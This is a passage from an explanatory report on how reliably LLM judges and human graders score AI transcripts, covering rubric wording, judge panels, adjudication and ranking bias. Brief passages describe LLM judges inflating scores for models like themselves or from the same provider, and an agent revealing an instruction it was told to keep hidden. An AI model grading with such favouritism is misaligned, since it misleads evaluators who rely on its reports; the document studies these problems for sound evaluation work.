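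Eighteen language models then judged the same cases. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items that a judge passes and the share of unmet items that it fails. Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, with 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding sessions, with 89.4 percent. The human groups averaged 94.5 percent on research reports and 90.5 percent on coding sessions.

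The best judges did about as well as people, but the comparison isn't exact. Whenever the two human groups agreed, their label became the final one, even if both were wrong, which favours the human groups. The judges also had an advantage, because the best of the 18 were picked on the same cases.

Peng and colleagues had also removed about 6 percent of the original items, including those that called for a subjective preference, combined several conditions, or lacked the evidence needed to check them. That was sensible for a benchmark that needs firm labels, but it means the results don't apply to an item such as "the plan is realistic". Even among the remaining items for research reports, GPT-5.4 scored lower on those about logic (86.4 percent) than on those about format (95.1 percent), although Gemini did equally well on both.

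The judges mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole item, or by adding requirements the item didn't contain. In a simplified example, an agent is told to protect secret keys and not to mention this rule. It refuses to show a key but explains that a rule forbids it. This explanation reveals its instructions, but the judge still passes the agent for keeping them hidden, apparently because the refusal was correct.

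The table compares these results with two other studies of yes-or-no items.

| Who was compared | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two human groups, agents' reports and coding sessions | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| One judge with itself over five runs, SWE Atlas | 99.2% unanimous | 0.98 |
| Pairs of judges, SWE Atlas | | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Judges with people, SWE Atlas | | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Two judges, research reports graded with Autorubric | 78.5% | 0.53 |

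For the repeated runs, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, and Raghavendra and colleagues compared its verdicts on 510 items. Its near-perfect consistency shows that a judge can be very stable when the items are specific, but its agreement with other judges and with people was clearly lower. The 0.88 for Opus 4.5 comes from only 200 human gradings, so it isn't reliably better than the 0.84 for GPT-5. The gradings covered work by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so each was partly grading its own work.

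Rao and Callison-Burch's lower figure comes from 931 items about 65 research questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked three AI systems' reports against every item. Kappa was 0.48 for minor items, 0.57 for supporting points and 0.53 for core findings. The difference between minor and core items is small enough to be due to chance. Kappa varied more between systems, from 0.65 for the weakest to 0.40 for the strongest.

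Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that both judges could easily see what the weakest system had left out. The strongest system also met more of the items, which by itself tends to lower kappa, but raw agreement fell too, from 82.9 to 75.4 percent. An evaluator who checks a rubric on weak agents may therefore overestimate how well it will work on strong ones.

In 452 of the 600 disputed cases, Gemini passed an item that Claude failed, so most of the disagreement between these judges reflected a difference in severity. A checklist does not remove such differences, because each grader still has to decide how much is enough for a yes. Disagreement was also more common on items about critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations (27.9 percent, against 21.5 percent overall). Graders have to judge quality on these items even though they can only answer yes or no.

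Turning a graded quality into yes-or-no items can create errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a judge on students' chemistry answers, using an existing rubric in which one item credits a full explanation and another credits a partial one. On the partial item for one question, the judge matched the human grader on only five of 32 answers, far fewer than guessing would. This is probably because the human ticked "partial" only when the explanation fell short of full, whereas the judge saw each item separately and may have counted full explanations as partial ones too. A single item with the options none, partial and full would avoid this.

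Items about how an agent reached its result may be harder to grade than items about the result itself. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants clear up missing or contradictory details in scientific requests by asking the user. On 80 cases, three LLM judges each agreed with a human grader 87.5 percent of the time on whether the final specification was right. Agreement fell to between 71 and 76 percent when the assistant was also required to settle every problem openly in the conversation. An assistant can guess a missing value correctly without asking, so a grader has to search the conversation and decide what counts as raising the issue. Grading reasoning depends heavily on judgements of this kind.

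### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree about a rubric item, its wording may allow more than one reading. An evaluator could find such items by comparing judges' verdicts and then rewrite them, without paying for human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea in October 2026, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance.

The study used three datasets that already had human labels. SummEval contains news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. HealthBench contains replies to medical questions, with physicians' verdicts on whether each reply met a criterion. USR Topical-Chat contains chatbot replies that annotators scored on six qualities. The five judges were three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

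An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the SummEval and USR rubrics into separate clauses, while the HealthBench criteria stayed as they were. The five judges marked each clause as passed, failed or not applicable on a fifth of the data. Han and Kim calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed about each clause and selected the most disputed ones, up to five and no more than half of the clauses for any quality. The model was given the texts the judges had disagreed on, along with their reasons, and rewrote these clauses, adding examples of a clear pass and a clear fail where possible. The judges then scored the rest of the data with the edited rubrics.

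Adding examples to any clause might raise agreement just as much as adding them to the disputed ones, so Han and Kim made a control rubric. The same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses, drawn at random from those not selected. Rewriting the disputed clauses would have to raise agreement more than this control did to show that the judges' disagreements were a good guide to which clauses to rewrite.

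The table shows the changes with their 95 percent intervals. Agreement among the judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured between the five judges' combined verdict and the human labels, using a different coefficient for each dataset.

| Dataset | Among judges, against the original rubric | Among judges, against the control | With people, against the original rubric |
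|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other, while rewriting other clauses did not. But the judges did not agree any more with the experts. Han and Kim explain that the editor cannot know which reading of an unclear clause the human annotators had in mind. In the van rubric, the editor might decide that coming down slowly counts as responding to the buyer. All five judges would then agree, even if the experts had meant only responses to the buyer's questions about the van.

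This explanation is plausible, but even if the editor had chosen the right readings, the experiment would have been very unlikely to detect a benefit. Averaging five judges already cancels much of their individual error. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one judge, the rise from 0.577 to 0.646 increases the reliability of the average only from 0.87 to 0.90. We would expect that to raise agreement with the experts by about 0.01, well inside the interval. The result does rule out a large improvement.

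On the other two datasets, no change met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance, which for agreement among judges was a gain of at least 0.05. The HealthBench test was unlikely to meet it, because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 15 percent of the cases. If those cases were about as disputed as the rest, the new wording would have had to remove roughly half of the judges' disagreement in them to raise overall alpha by 0.05. On SummEval, new wording removed about a sixth of the disagreement. The five rewritten HealthBench criteria also had no examples attached. The apparent fall in agreement with physicians was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons.

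On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities. Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.659 to 0.685, and the control edit raised it to 0.678, so most of the small gain came from editing the rubric at all, not from targeting the disputed clauses.

Han and Kim also compared how well judges using each of the two edited rubrics agreed with people. The rubric with the disputed clauses rewritten did slightly worse than the control on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, though every interval included zero. They recommend using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The evidence for this is limited, but the advice is sound because the judges' verdicts alone can't show what the annotators meant.

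### Which changes bring judges closer to people?

Adding examples to a rubric seems to help. Huynh, Gomez and colleagues studied changes to rubrics for essays and instruction-following in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). As Han and Kim summarise the results, representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to raise agreement with people, while greater complexity lowered it. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues also found that concrete examples helped, but that agreement fell when a language model elaborated the criteria.

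The benefit can be small. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, giving the judge five graded answers as examples raised accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 percent. Of the 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

Han and Kim's editor also rewrote each whole rubric once, without seeing any disagreements, and this changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The editor had instructions not to add new ideas, which may explain why its rewrites did no harm while the elaborations in *ResearchRubrics* did. A model that adds detail can introduce requirements the human graders never applied.

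Splitting a rubric into a list isn't enough to improve agreement. When Han and Kim presented the original rubrics as lists but still had each judge give a single score, alpha fell slightly on SummEval (from 0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (from 0.375 to 0.358). The judges had more to read and still had to combine the clauses themselves.

Negative wording also causes errors. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply failed this criterion because it asked for more information, but then marked the criterion as met. Raghavendra and colleagues have the judge report only whether an unwanted feature is present, and a program converts the answer into a pass or a fail.

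How strictly a judge reads the rubric items also matters, but no single instruction suits every judge. When Peng and colleagues told judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence, balanced accuracy on coding sessions rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6. They tested the instruction on only a fifth of the cases, so smaller changes may be noise.

Research on classroom rubrics reached a similar view long before LLM judges existed. In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the task, and supported by examples or training. They also concluded that a rubric alone does not make the judgement valid.

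### Counting levels of reasoning

Evaluators can sometimes replace part of a grade with a calculation. In games such as the 11–20 Game described earlier, they can measure depth by counting how many times a player works out a best reply.

This works only if each depth leads to a different move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* gives a case where it fails. Two players divide a pool of goods, and each gets what they claim only if the claims fit together. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims everything else. The best reply to that is to claim the original bundle, so a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

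The researchers therefore built games in which a player's move shows their depth of reasoning. In one, five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. A player earns a large bonus for choosing a number exactly three below one neighbour's and a small bonus for choosing a number exactly seven above the other's. If a level 0 player chooses 20, players at levels 1 to 9 choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Since the numbers sometimes rise, a language model can't find the answer by subtracting three each time.

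The LLM judge extracted the values from each model's reasoning without seeing the model's move, the opponent's description or the correct depth. The researchers could then compare the depth of the stated reasoning with the depth of the move. The two usually matched when the models received a description of how their opponent reasoned. The models' errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from working out a reply incorrectly.

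People can also code depth of reasoning from free text. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), 72 students each suggested a move to a teammate and wrote a message arguing for it. Two research assistants separately recorded the lowest level consistent with each message. They then saw the suggested move and recorded the highest level consistent with both. A range reflects the uncertainty in a vague message better than a single number does, and the assistants could leave the field blank if they had too little evidence.

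The count still depends on where the reasoning starts. In one version of the 11–20 Game, the boxes are in a row, numbered from 19 down to 11 and then 20. A player earns the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. If level 0 chooses 20, level 1 chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and only a level-9 player reaches 19. Many students chose 19, but they are unlikely to have reasoned nine steps ahead. Of the 31 students whom the assistants classified as level 0 in this game, eight suggested 19 and only 12 suggested 20, so a choice that looks like nine steps of reasoning may involve no strategic reasoning at all.

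Greater depth can make a strategy worse. Against a level-0 opponent, the best reply takes one step of reasoning, and a player who takes five will usually earn less. The measure also covers only one kind of depth. A van seller who considers a mechanic's inspection, the buyer's anger and a later claim for damages is considering several consequences, but they don't form a sequence of best replies.

### Giving the judge a chess engine

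In chess, evaluators can check strategy itself with an engine, which searches far ahead, recommends moves and estimates how much better or worse each one leaves the player. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), Kim, Goh and colleagues gave an LLM judge guidance from an expert chess model when it evaluated written commentary on moves.

Suppose a player writes that a pawn is free to take, but the engine shows that the opponent's best reply would win a rook. With the engine's analysis, a language model judge can mark the claim as false even if it would have missed that reply on its own. It still has to compare the player's words with the analysis, but this is easier than working out the position.

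The engine evaluates moves, not the reasoning behind them. A player can find the best move by a false argument, or give a sensible argument for a move that fails only because of a reply twelve moves later. A judge that relies on the engine's verdict may grade both arguments wrongly. Engines also usually score a move against the opponent's best replies, so a trap that a human would probably fall into scores low. In the van sale, much of the strategy is predicting what an ordinary buyer will notice, which no engine can calculate.

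## What do averaging, discussion and adjudication add?

Averaging several graders' scores removes much of their random error. Discussion and adjudication (settling a disagreement by talking, by a rule or with a further grader) produce one agreed score, which seems about as accurate as the average. None of these methods removes an error that all the graders share.

### How many graders are enough?

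Suppose each grader's score is the transcript's real quality plus an error, and different graders' errors are unrelated. If quality has variance $V_q$ and one grader's error has variance $V_e$, the reliability of a single score is

$$r = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}$$

Averaging *k* scores leaves the quality part unchanged, but the errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to $V_e/k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

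$$r_k = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The second form comes from multiplying the top and bottom by $k/(V_q + V_e)$. Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910.

In the Melbourne test of the intelligence rubric, one grader's total had a reliability of 0.366. From this, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.63 for the average of three graders and 0.90 for the average of fifteen. The published values are 0.608 and 0.897. The ICC for an average follows from the single-grader ICC by the same algebra as the formula, so the match for fifteen graders is not evidence for it. The 0.608 doesn't follow exactly from 0.366, so it must come from a separate calculation and is a slightly better test.

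To find how many graders a target reliability *R* requires, solve for *k*:

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

For a target of 0.80 this gives 0.80 × 0.634 / (0.366 × 0.20) = 6.9, so the evaluator needs seven graders. A target of 0.90 requires 16 graders. The first additional grader helps most, raising reliability from 0.37 to 0.54, while the seventh raises it only from 0.78 to 0.80. If one law student's reliability in the court study really is 0.09, reaching 0.80 would require 41 students. In that case, the evaluator would do better to change the rubric or the choice of texts instead of adding graders.

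### Why panels of language models gain less

Different LLM judges often make the same errors, so the formula overstates the benefit of averaging their scores. Suppose 50 percent of the variance in each judge's scores comes from the quality of the reasoning, 20 percent from a preference for confident prose that all the judges share, and 30 percent from errors unique to that judge. Any two judges' scores then correlate at 0.70, because the correlation reflects the shared preference as well as quality. Putting 0.70 into the formula gives the middle column of this table, but only the last column measures quality.

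| Judges in the panel | Reliability the formula predicts | Share of variance due to quality |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The middle column correctly predicts how closely the panel would agree with another panel of similar judges. But averaging doesn't reduce the shared 20 percent, so averaging five of these judges removes only about as much error as averaging two independent ones.

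Real panels show the same limit. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge 64 chatbot replies to messages portraying psychosis. The models answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. Cohen's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. The majority vote's kappa was 0.74, slightly below Gemini's.

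The vote did better than the judges' average of 0.66, but no better than the best judge. Voting is therefore useful to an evaluator who has no human labels and can't tell which judge is best. Agreement was still low on a vague criterion, however. The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared two ways of combining judges. Three inexpensive open-weight models marked 1,000 attempts at olympiad problems, with a reference solution to consult. Human experts had already graded the attempts from 0 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The table gives precision (the share of proofs passed by the judges that the experts had also passed) and recall (the share of proofs passed by the experts that the judges passed).

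| Judge or rule | Agreement on pass or fail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 64.0% | 95.3% |
| Pass if at least two judges pass | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Pass only if all three judges pass | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% |

The majority vote again failed to beat the best single judge. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof gave the highest agreement, but its lead over DeepSeek was well within the margin of error. Grayzel predicted that this rule would win outright on 600 proofs not used in choosing it, but it didn't. Its precision was still higher on those proofs, at 86.1 percent against 77.6 percent for the majority vote. Grayzel therefore recommends unanimity when passing a wrong proof would be a serious mistake. An evaluator labelling deceptive intent has the same choice,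 because requiring every judge to answer yes will protect more honest agents from false accusations but miss more deceptive ones.

The judges' errors also overlap strongly. The experts failed 659 proofs, and the published rates imply that all three judges passed about 45 of these. If the judges had erred independently, they would all have passed only about three. The experts may have been wrong to fail some of the 45. The scoring scale could also be partly responsible, because the judges' instructions allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7, so a judge had to give a proof worth a 4 or 5 either a 1 or a pass.

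*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice a risk in a task and respond safely. Five LLM judges labelled actions as safe or unsafe, and each matched the human label 71 to 77 percent of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 89 percent of the time. The actual majority vote was right on 66 of 84 actions (79 percent), one more action than the best single judge.

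Agreement among these judges was more useful as a sign of which labels to trust. Across all the kinds of label in the study, unanimous judges matched the human label on 84 of 86 items. When the panel had a winner but was not unanimous, the winning label was right on only about 89 of 140. An evaluator could accept the unanimous labels and have people check the others. We can't be sure how much work this would save, because Shang and colleagues deliberately included items on which judges disagreed. Accepting unanimous labels would also be less safe for the proofs, where about one in seven unanimous passes was wrong.

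### Ways to settle a disagreement

When two graders give the van agent's strategy a 4 and a 2, the evaluator can simply record the average, 3. Testing agencies also use more elaborate procedures:

| Form of adjudication | What happens | Result for the van agent |
|---|---|---|
| Third grader, all scores kept (parity) | A third person grades the transcript without seeing the earlier scores. The evaluator averages all three. | If the third score is 5, the result is 3.67. |
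| Third grader, nearest scores kept (tertium quid) | The evaluator averages the third score with whichever original score is closer and discards the other. | If the third score is 5, the result is 4.5. |
| Expert decision | A more experienced grader reads the transcript, and that person's score replaces both. | Whatever the expert gives |
| Discussion to consensus | Each grader explains their score and points to passages. Either may change their mind, and they record a joint score. | Whatever they agree on |
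| Review above a set gap | The evaluator averages small differences and sends larger ones to one of the procedures above. | Review if the limit is one point, otherwise 3 |

The experts who scored possible scheming incidents used a gap rule with discussion, and QEDBench used a third expert for disputed proofs.

The method used to resolve differences between raters' scores can change how reliable the scores appear. Johnson et al. (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four common methods on writing samples. They found that some were associated with higher reliability than others, but that this reliability may be artificially inflated. They also found that the choice of method may change how many samples pass.

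Adjudication by tertium quid can inflate agreement. Suppose two graders ignore the transcripts and choose scores from 1 to 5 at random. Their scores will be within one point of each other 52 percent of the time. When the gap is larger, a third grader also chooses a score at random, and the evaluator keeps it along with whichever of the first two scores is nearer. Because this rule discards the score that disagrees more with the third, the two retained scores are within one point of each other 95 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha with the interval distance is 0.79 instead of 0.

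This may partly explain a result from Elosua Oliden, who compared parity, tertium quid and the average of two graders' scores on a writing test for a professional setting. Tertium quid did best on measures of reliability, but its scores were worse at reflecting a single underlying quality.

A better test is whether a procedure brings scores closer to those of experts. Johnson, Penny and colleagues tested this in 2005, using a committee of expert graders as the standard. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) reports that, in their study, scores reached by discussion and by averaging were almost equally close to the committee's for overall quality, style, conventions and sentence formation. Discussion came slightly closer for content and organisation, the two criteria most like reasoning quality.

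Discussion could also just let the more forceful grader prevail. In the 2005 study, the joint score matched one grader's original score more often than the other's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Where one grader's score had prevailed, the joint scores still correlated at 0.86 with the committee's, so dominance seems to have done little harm. Lindhardsen recorded ten pairs of experienced graders discussing English essays by Danish students. Some graders talked more than their partners, but she found signs that both contributed meaningfully, and the graders thought they had reached the most accurate scores they could. Their confidence is weak evidence, because she had no expert scores to compare with theirs.

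*A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance* reports mixed results from research on whether discussion resolves disagreements well. Ahmadi suggests using discussion for training instead. His five graders came to understand the criteria better and scored more quickly and confidently. Marcoci and colleagues similarly found that students agreed more after practising together, though that evidence was also uncertain.

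### Does a large gap mean a large error?

Sending only large disagreements to review saves money, but a large gap between scores doesn't always mean that their average is wrong. Suppose two graders each score every transcript either one point too high or one point too low, at random. When their scores differ by two points, the average is exactly right, and when they agree, it is off by one point. Review would then cover only the transcripts whose average was already right.

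If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large for both graders, the gap between their scores gives no information about the error in the average. A third score would then help as much on a randomly chosen transcript as on one with a large gap. The gap rule works best when errors are rare blunders, such as overlooking that the van agent accepts a forbidden price. A large gap then probably means that one grader has missed something, and a third reader or a short discussion can correct the error.

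Replacing both graders' scores with an expert's also discards two readings. In the Melbourne data, the average of two graders has an expected reliability of 0.54, against 0.37 for one. An expert's single score would therefore have to be much more reliable than an ordinary grader's to improve on that average.

A study of a writing exam by Center for Assessment (2021) shows how much disagreement can remain after adjudication. Two teams graded the same papers, and the researchers tried different rules for adjudicating disputes within each team. Under every rule, the number of papers that only one team failed was at least half the number that both teams failed. One possible rule for a paper with a split verdict was to add its two highest scores, which favours passing because it drops the lowest. The exam's main protection was that each student would write three papers and pass or fail on the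 total, so no decision depended on one disputed paper.

### Keeping the original labels

Agreement after adjudication doesn't measure reliability, because graders who have settled every difference agree perfectly. Reese and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.80 from their two human graders' independent answers before the graders discussed the disputed ones. If they had published only the consensus, readers couldn't have told whether the graders began at 0.80 or 0.20. Readers also need the original kappa to know how closely an LLM judge could match the consensus.

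*AURA-Eval* keeps the two stages apart. Its human graders judged how well an agent's reasoning recognised a risk, on four ordered levels from no recognition to predicting a specific consequence. They also classified the agent's action into six types, such as asking for confirmation or refusing, and as safe or unsafe. The procedure was as follows:

1. Six people went through the rubric together and agreed on what the labels meant.
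2. Three of them labelled each item independently, without seeing the LLM judges' answers. Each item needed only one of the three kinds of label.
3. Reviewers examined the cases that remained unresolved and gave each a final label.
4. The researchers stored this label separately and left the three original ones unchanged.
5. They dropped eight of the 251 items. Four had no clear user request, and the other four had more than one defensible label.

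On the remaining items, average agreement between pairs of graders was 63.8 percent for risk recognition (Krippendorff's alpha 0.51), 78.4 percent for the type of action (0.73) and 88.9 percent for safety (0.76). Risk recognition, the graded judgement of reasoning, was thus the least reliable of the three, although alpha apparently treated the grades as unordered, so near misses counted as full disagreements. Shang and colleagues therefore use risk recognition only for diagnosis and base their main claims on the two action labels.

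Their overall alpha of 0.742 is less informative because it pools all three kinds of label. It therefore treats "refuses" versus "safe" as a possible chance disagreement, although no grader ever had to choose between them. Correcting for chance separately within each kind gives about 0.65, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. The stored labels and separate figures allow a reader to make this correction.

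### Is disagreement always an error?

Evaluators have good reasons to want one reference label per item. They can calculate a judge's accuracy only against some standard, and many disagreements come from a grader's mistake. If one grader noticed that the van agent had put a $1,200 repair at $120 and the other didn't, an evaluator shouldn't record their correctness scores as equally good opinions.

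Others hold that some items have more than one reasonable grade. Lindhardsen describes a tradition in essay assessment that doesn't treat differences between graders as measurement error, because readers can learn from each other's interpretations. But those graders still finish with a joint score. Romberg and colleagues go further and argue for publishing every annotator's score.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss texts they had classified differently. Whether they reached agreement depended on how much and why they had first disagreed, and on how much and how well they discussed the case. For an evaluator, why graders disagree matters more than whether they end up agreeing. If a grader changes a score after being shown the $120 error, the disagreement came from a mistake. But the rubric probably allows both grades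 if two graders accept all the same facts and still differ on whether a good opening price makes up for having no plan for a cold start. A grader may also give way just to end the discussion, so consensus doesn't prove that only one grade was reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to testing LLM judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call an item indeterminate if its criteria allow several reasonable ratings. Graders usually have to pick one, and people may pick differently from a language model even when both would accept the same set. Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose asking graders to mark every rating they consider reasonable.

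Suppose 60 of 100 van transcripts have one reasonable grade, and the other 40 could reasonably get either a 3 or a 4. When people must choose, most of them give these 40 a 3. Judge A grades all 60 clear transcripts correctly and gives the other 40 a 4. Judge B gets ten of the clear ones wrong but gives the other 40 a 3.

| Standard | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches the most common human grade | 60% | 90% |
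| Gives a grade that people consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

An evaluator using the single label would choose judge B, even though only B makes real mistakes. Across 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices could select judges that did considerably worse than those their method selected.

Accepting several grades can also make a judge look too good. If people consider 2, 3 and 4 reasonable for every transcript, a judge that always answers 3 will get a perfect score. The evaluator should report how many grades people accepted on average, and how well a judge would score by always giving the same grade. If transcripts scored 4 or more go to a specialist, somebody must still decide whether to send those that could be a 3 or a 4. Counting these transcripts at least shows how many decisions depend on that choice.

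Correctness can usually be given a single label, since a step either follows or doesn't, but strategic quality often has more than one defensible grade unless the rubric fixes how to weigh one strength against another. *AURA-Eval* drops its four indeterminate items, which is reasonable for so few. A study of strategy that dropped every transcript with two defensible grades might test its judge only on the easy ones.

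### What adjudication cannot repair

Adjudication starts from a disagreement, so it misses errors that the graders share. If both graders give a 5 to a polished plan that ends below the owner's minimum, no rule based on the gap between their scores will send it to a third reader.

Adjudication also can't correct the score of a transcript that only one person graded. Many testing programmes have a second grader for only some of the responses, and Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* warns that correcting disagreements only in those responses risks unfairness, because test takers should receive comparable treatment. In an AI evaluation, if one model had more of its transcripts graded twice than another, its scores would contain fewer uncorrected blunders. Measuring agreement on a sample doesn't create this problem, as long as the evaluator treats every transcript's final score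 in the same way.

An evaluator needs a standard from outside the group to find errors that graders share. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes mixing in responses that experts have already scored and checking each grader against them. Graders who do badly may need retraining, and someone else may rescore their work. The same check works for a panel of LLM judges. It would reveal their shared bias toward confident prose if the expert-scored transcripts included some that were confident but wrong, and if the experts had not been misled too.

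## How much does unreliable grading distort findings about AI systems?

Unreliable grading can leave a ranking of AI models almost unchanged but still misclassify a quarter of the transcripts near a pass mark. The amount of distortion depends on how the evaluator uses the scores and on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors raise some scores and lower others without any pattern. Systematic errors shift scores in the same direction whenever some condition holds, such as when a particular model wrote the text.

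### Ranking models

Suppose an evaluator compares van-selling agents built on models A and B. A's strategies are better by 0.2 points on average, but the judge scores B 0.3 points too high because of its style. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of one point, including the judge's random error.

| Transcripts per model | Chance that an unbiased judge ranks A first | Chance that the biased judge does |
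|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 84% | 31% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 6% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Random grading errors cancel in a large average, so grading more transcripts makes a comparison between two models more accurate if the judge is unbiased. If the judge favors one model, more transcripts only make the wrong result look more certain. A judge that was equally harsh to both models would not distort the comparison.

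*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. A judge marked a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Judges also understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves. These errors make the differences between models look smaller than they are, and the paper recommends measuring the judge's error separately for each model it grades.

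### Why averages agree better than single scores

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues tested an automatic grader on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts scored 14 models' proofs from 0 to 7. The grader, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the same proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines. The models' average scores from the experts and the grader correlated at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

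The grader was less reliable on individual proofs. It tended to score too high and sometimes missed serious errors of logic, such as one proof's inference that if A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then B ≥ C. It could also be too harsh. An expert gave 6 points to an unfamiliar solution that left out one condition, but the grader marked it entirely wrong. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend that humans check individual grades, and they base their main results on the experts' scores.

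A simple calculation shows how averages can agree so much better. Suppose two graders' scores share 0.3 points of variance that comes from differences between models and 0.3 from differences between one model's proofs. Each grader adds 0.4 of random error. On single proofs, their scores correlate at 0.60. If they average 30 proofs per model, only the differences between models keep their full size, and the correlation becomes

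$$\frac{0.3 + 0.3/30}{0.3 + 0.3/30 + 0.4/30} = 0.96$$

But averaging improves agreement only when the models really differ. If they don't, and the whole 0.6 of shared variance comes from differences between proofs, the correlation between averages is still 0.60, because averaging shrinks the real differences between proofs as fast as it shrinks the errors.

The 14 models' expert scores on the advanced problems ranged from 2.9 to 65.7 percent, and the top model alone accounts for about 60 percent of the variance. Even with a correlation of 0.93, predicting a model's expert score from its automatic score is typically off by about six percentage points. Four models had expert scores between 17.6 and 20.5 percent, too close for the grader to rank reliably. Favouritism wouldn't necessarily lower the correlation either. The three systems that experts scored highest on these problems all used Gemini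 models, so a Gemini-based grader that favoured Gemini models might have had a higher correlation as a result.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) reports agreement at both levels. Ten language models planned simulated chemistry experiments to find out which of 20 reaction mechanisms was at work. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the models' reasoning as 0, 1 or 2 on several qualities. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 of the reasoning traces, six per model, on two of these qualities. "Prediction" is whether the model said how the result would differ between mechanisms, and "design" is whether the proposed experiment tested that difference. The table gives rank correlations.

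| Quality and level | Between the experts | First expert with judges | Second expert with judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction, single traces | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Prediction, model averages | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Design, single traces | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Design, model averages | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The prediction scores follow the expected pattern, but on design the experts agreed less about the models than about single traces. That could happen if the models had similar design scores, but with only ten averages of six traces each, the 95 percent interval for the 0.60 estimate runs from −0.26 to 0.91. Kuroki and colleagues reasonably treat the prediction scores as validated for this task and the design scores as only partly supported.

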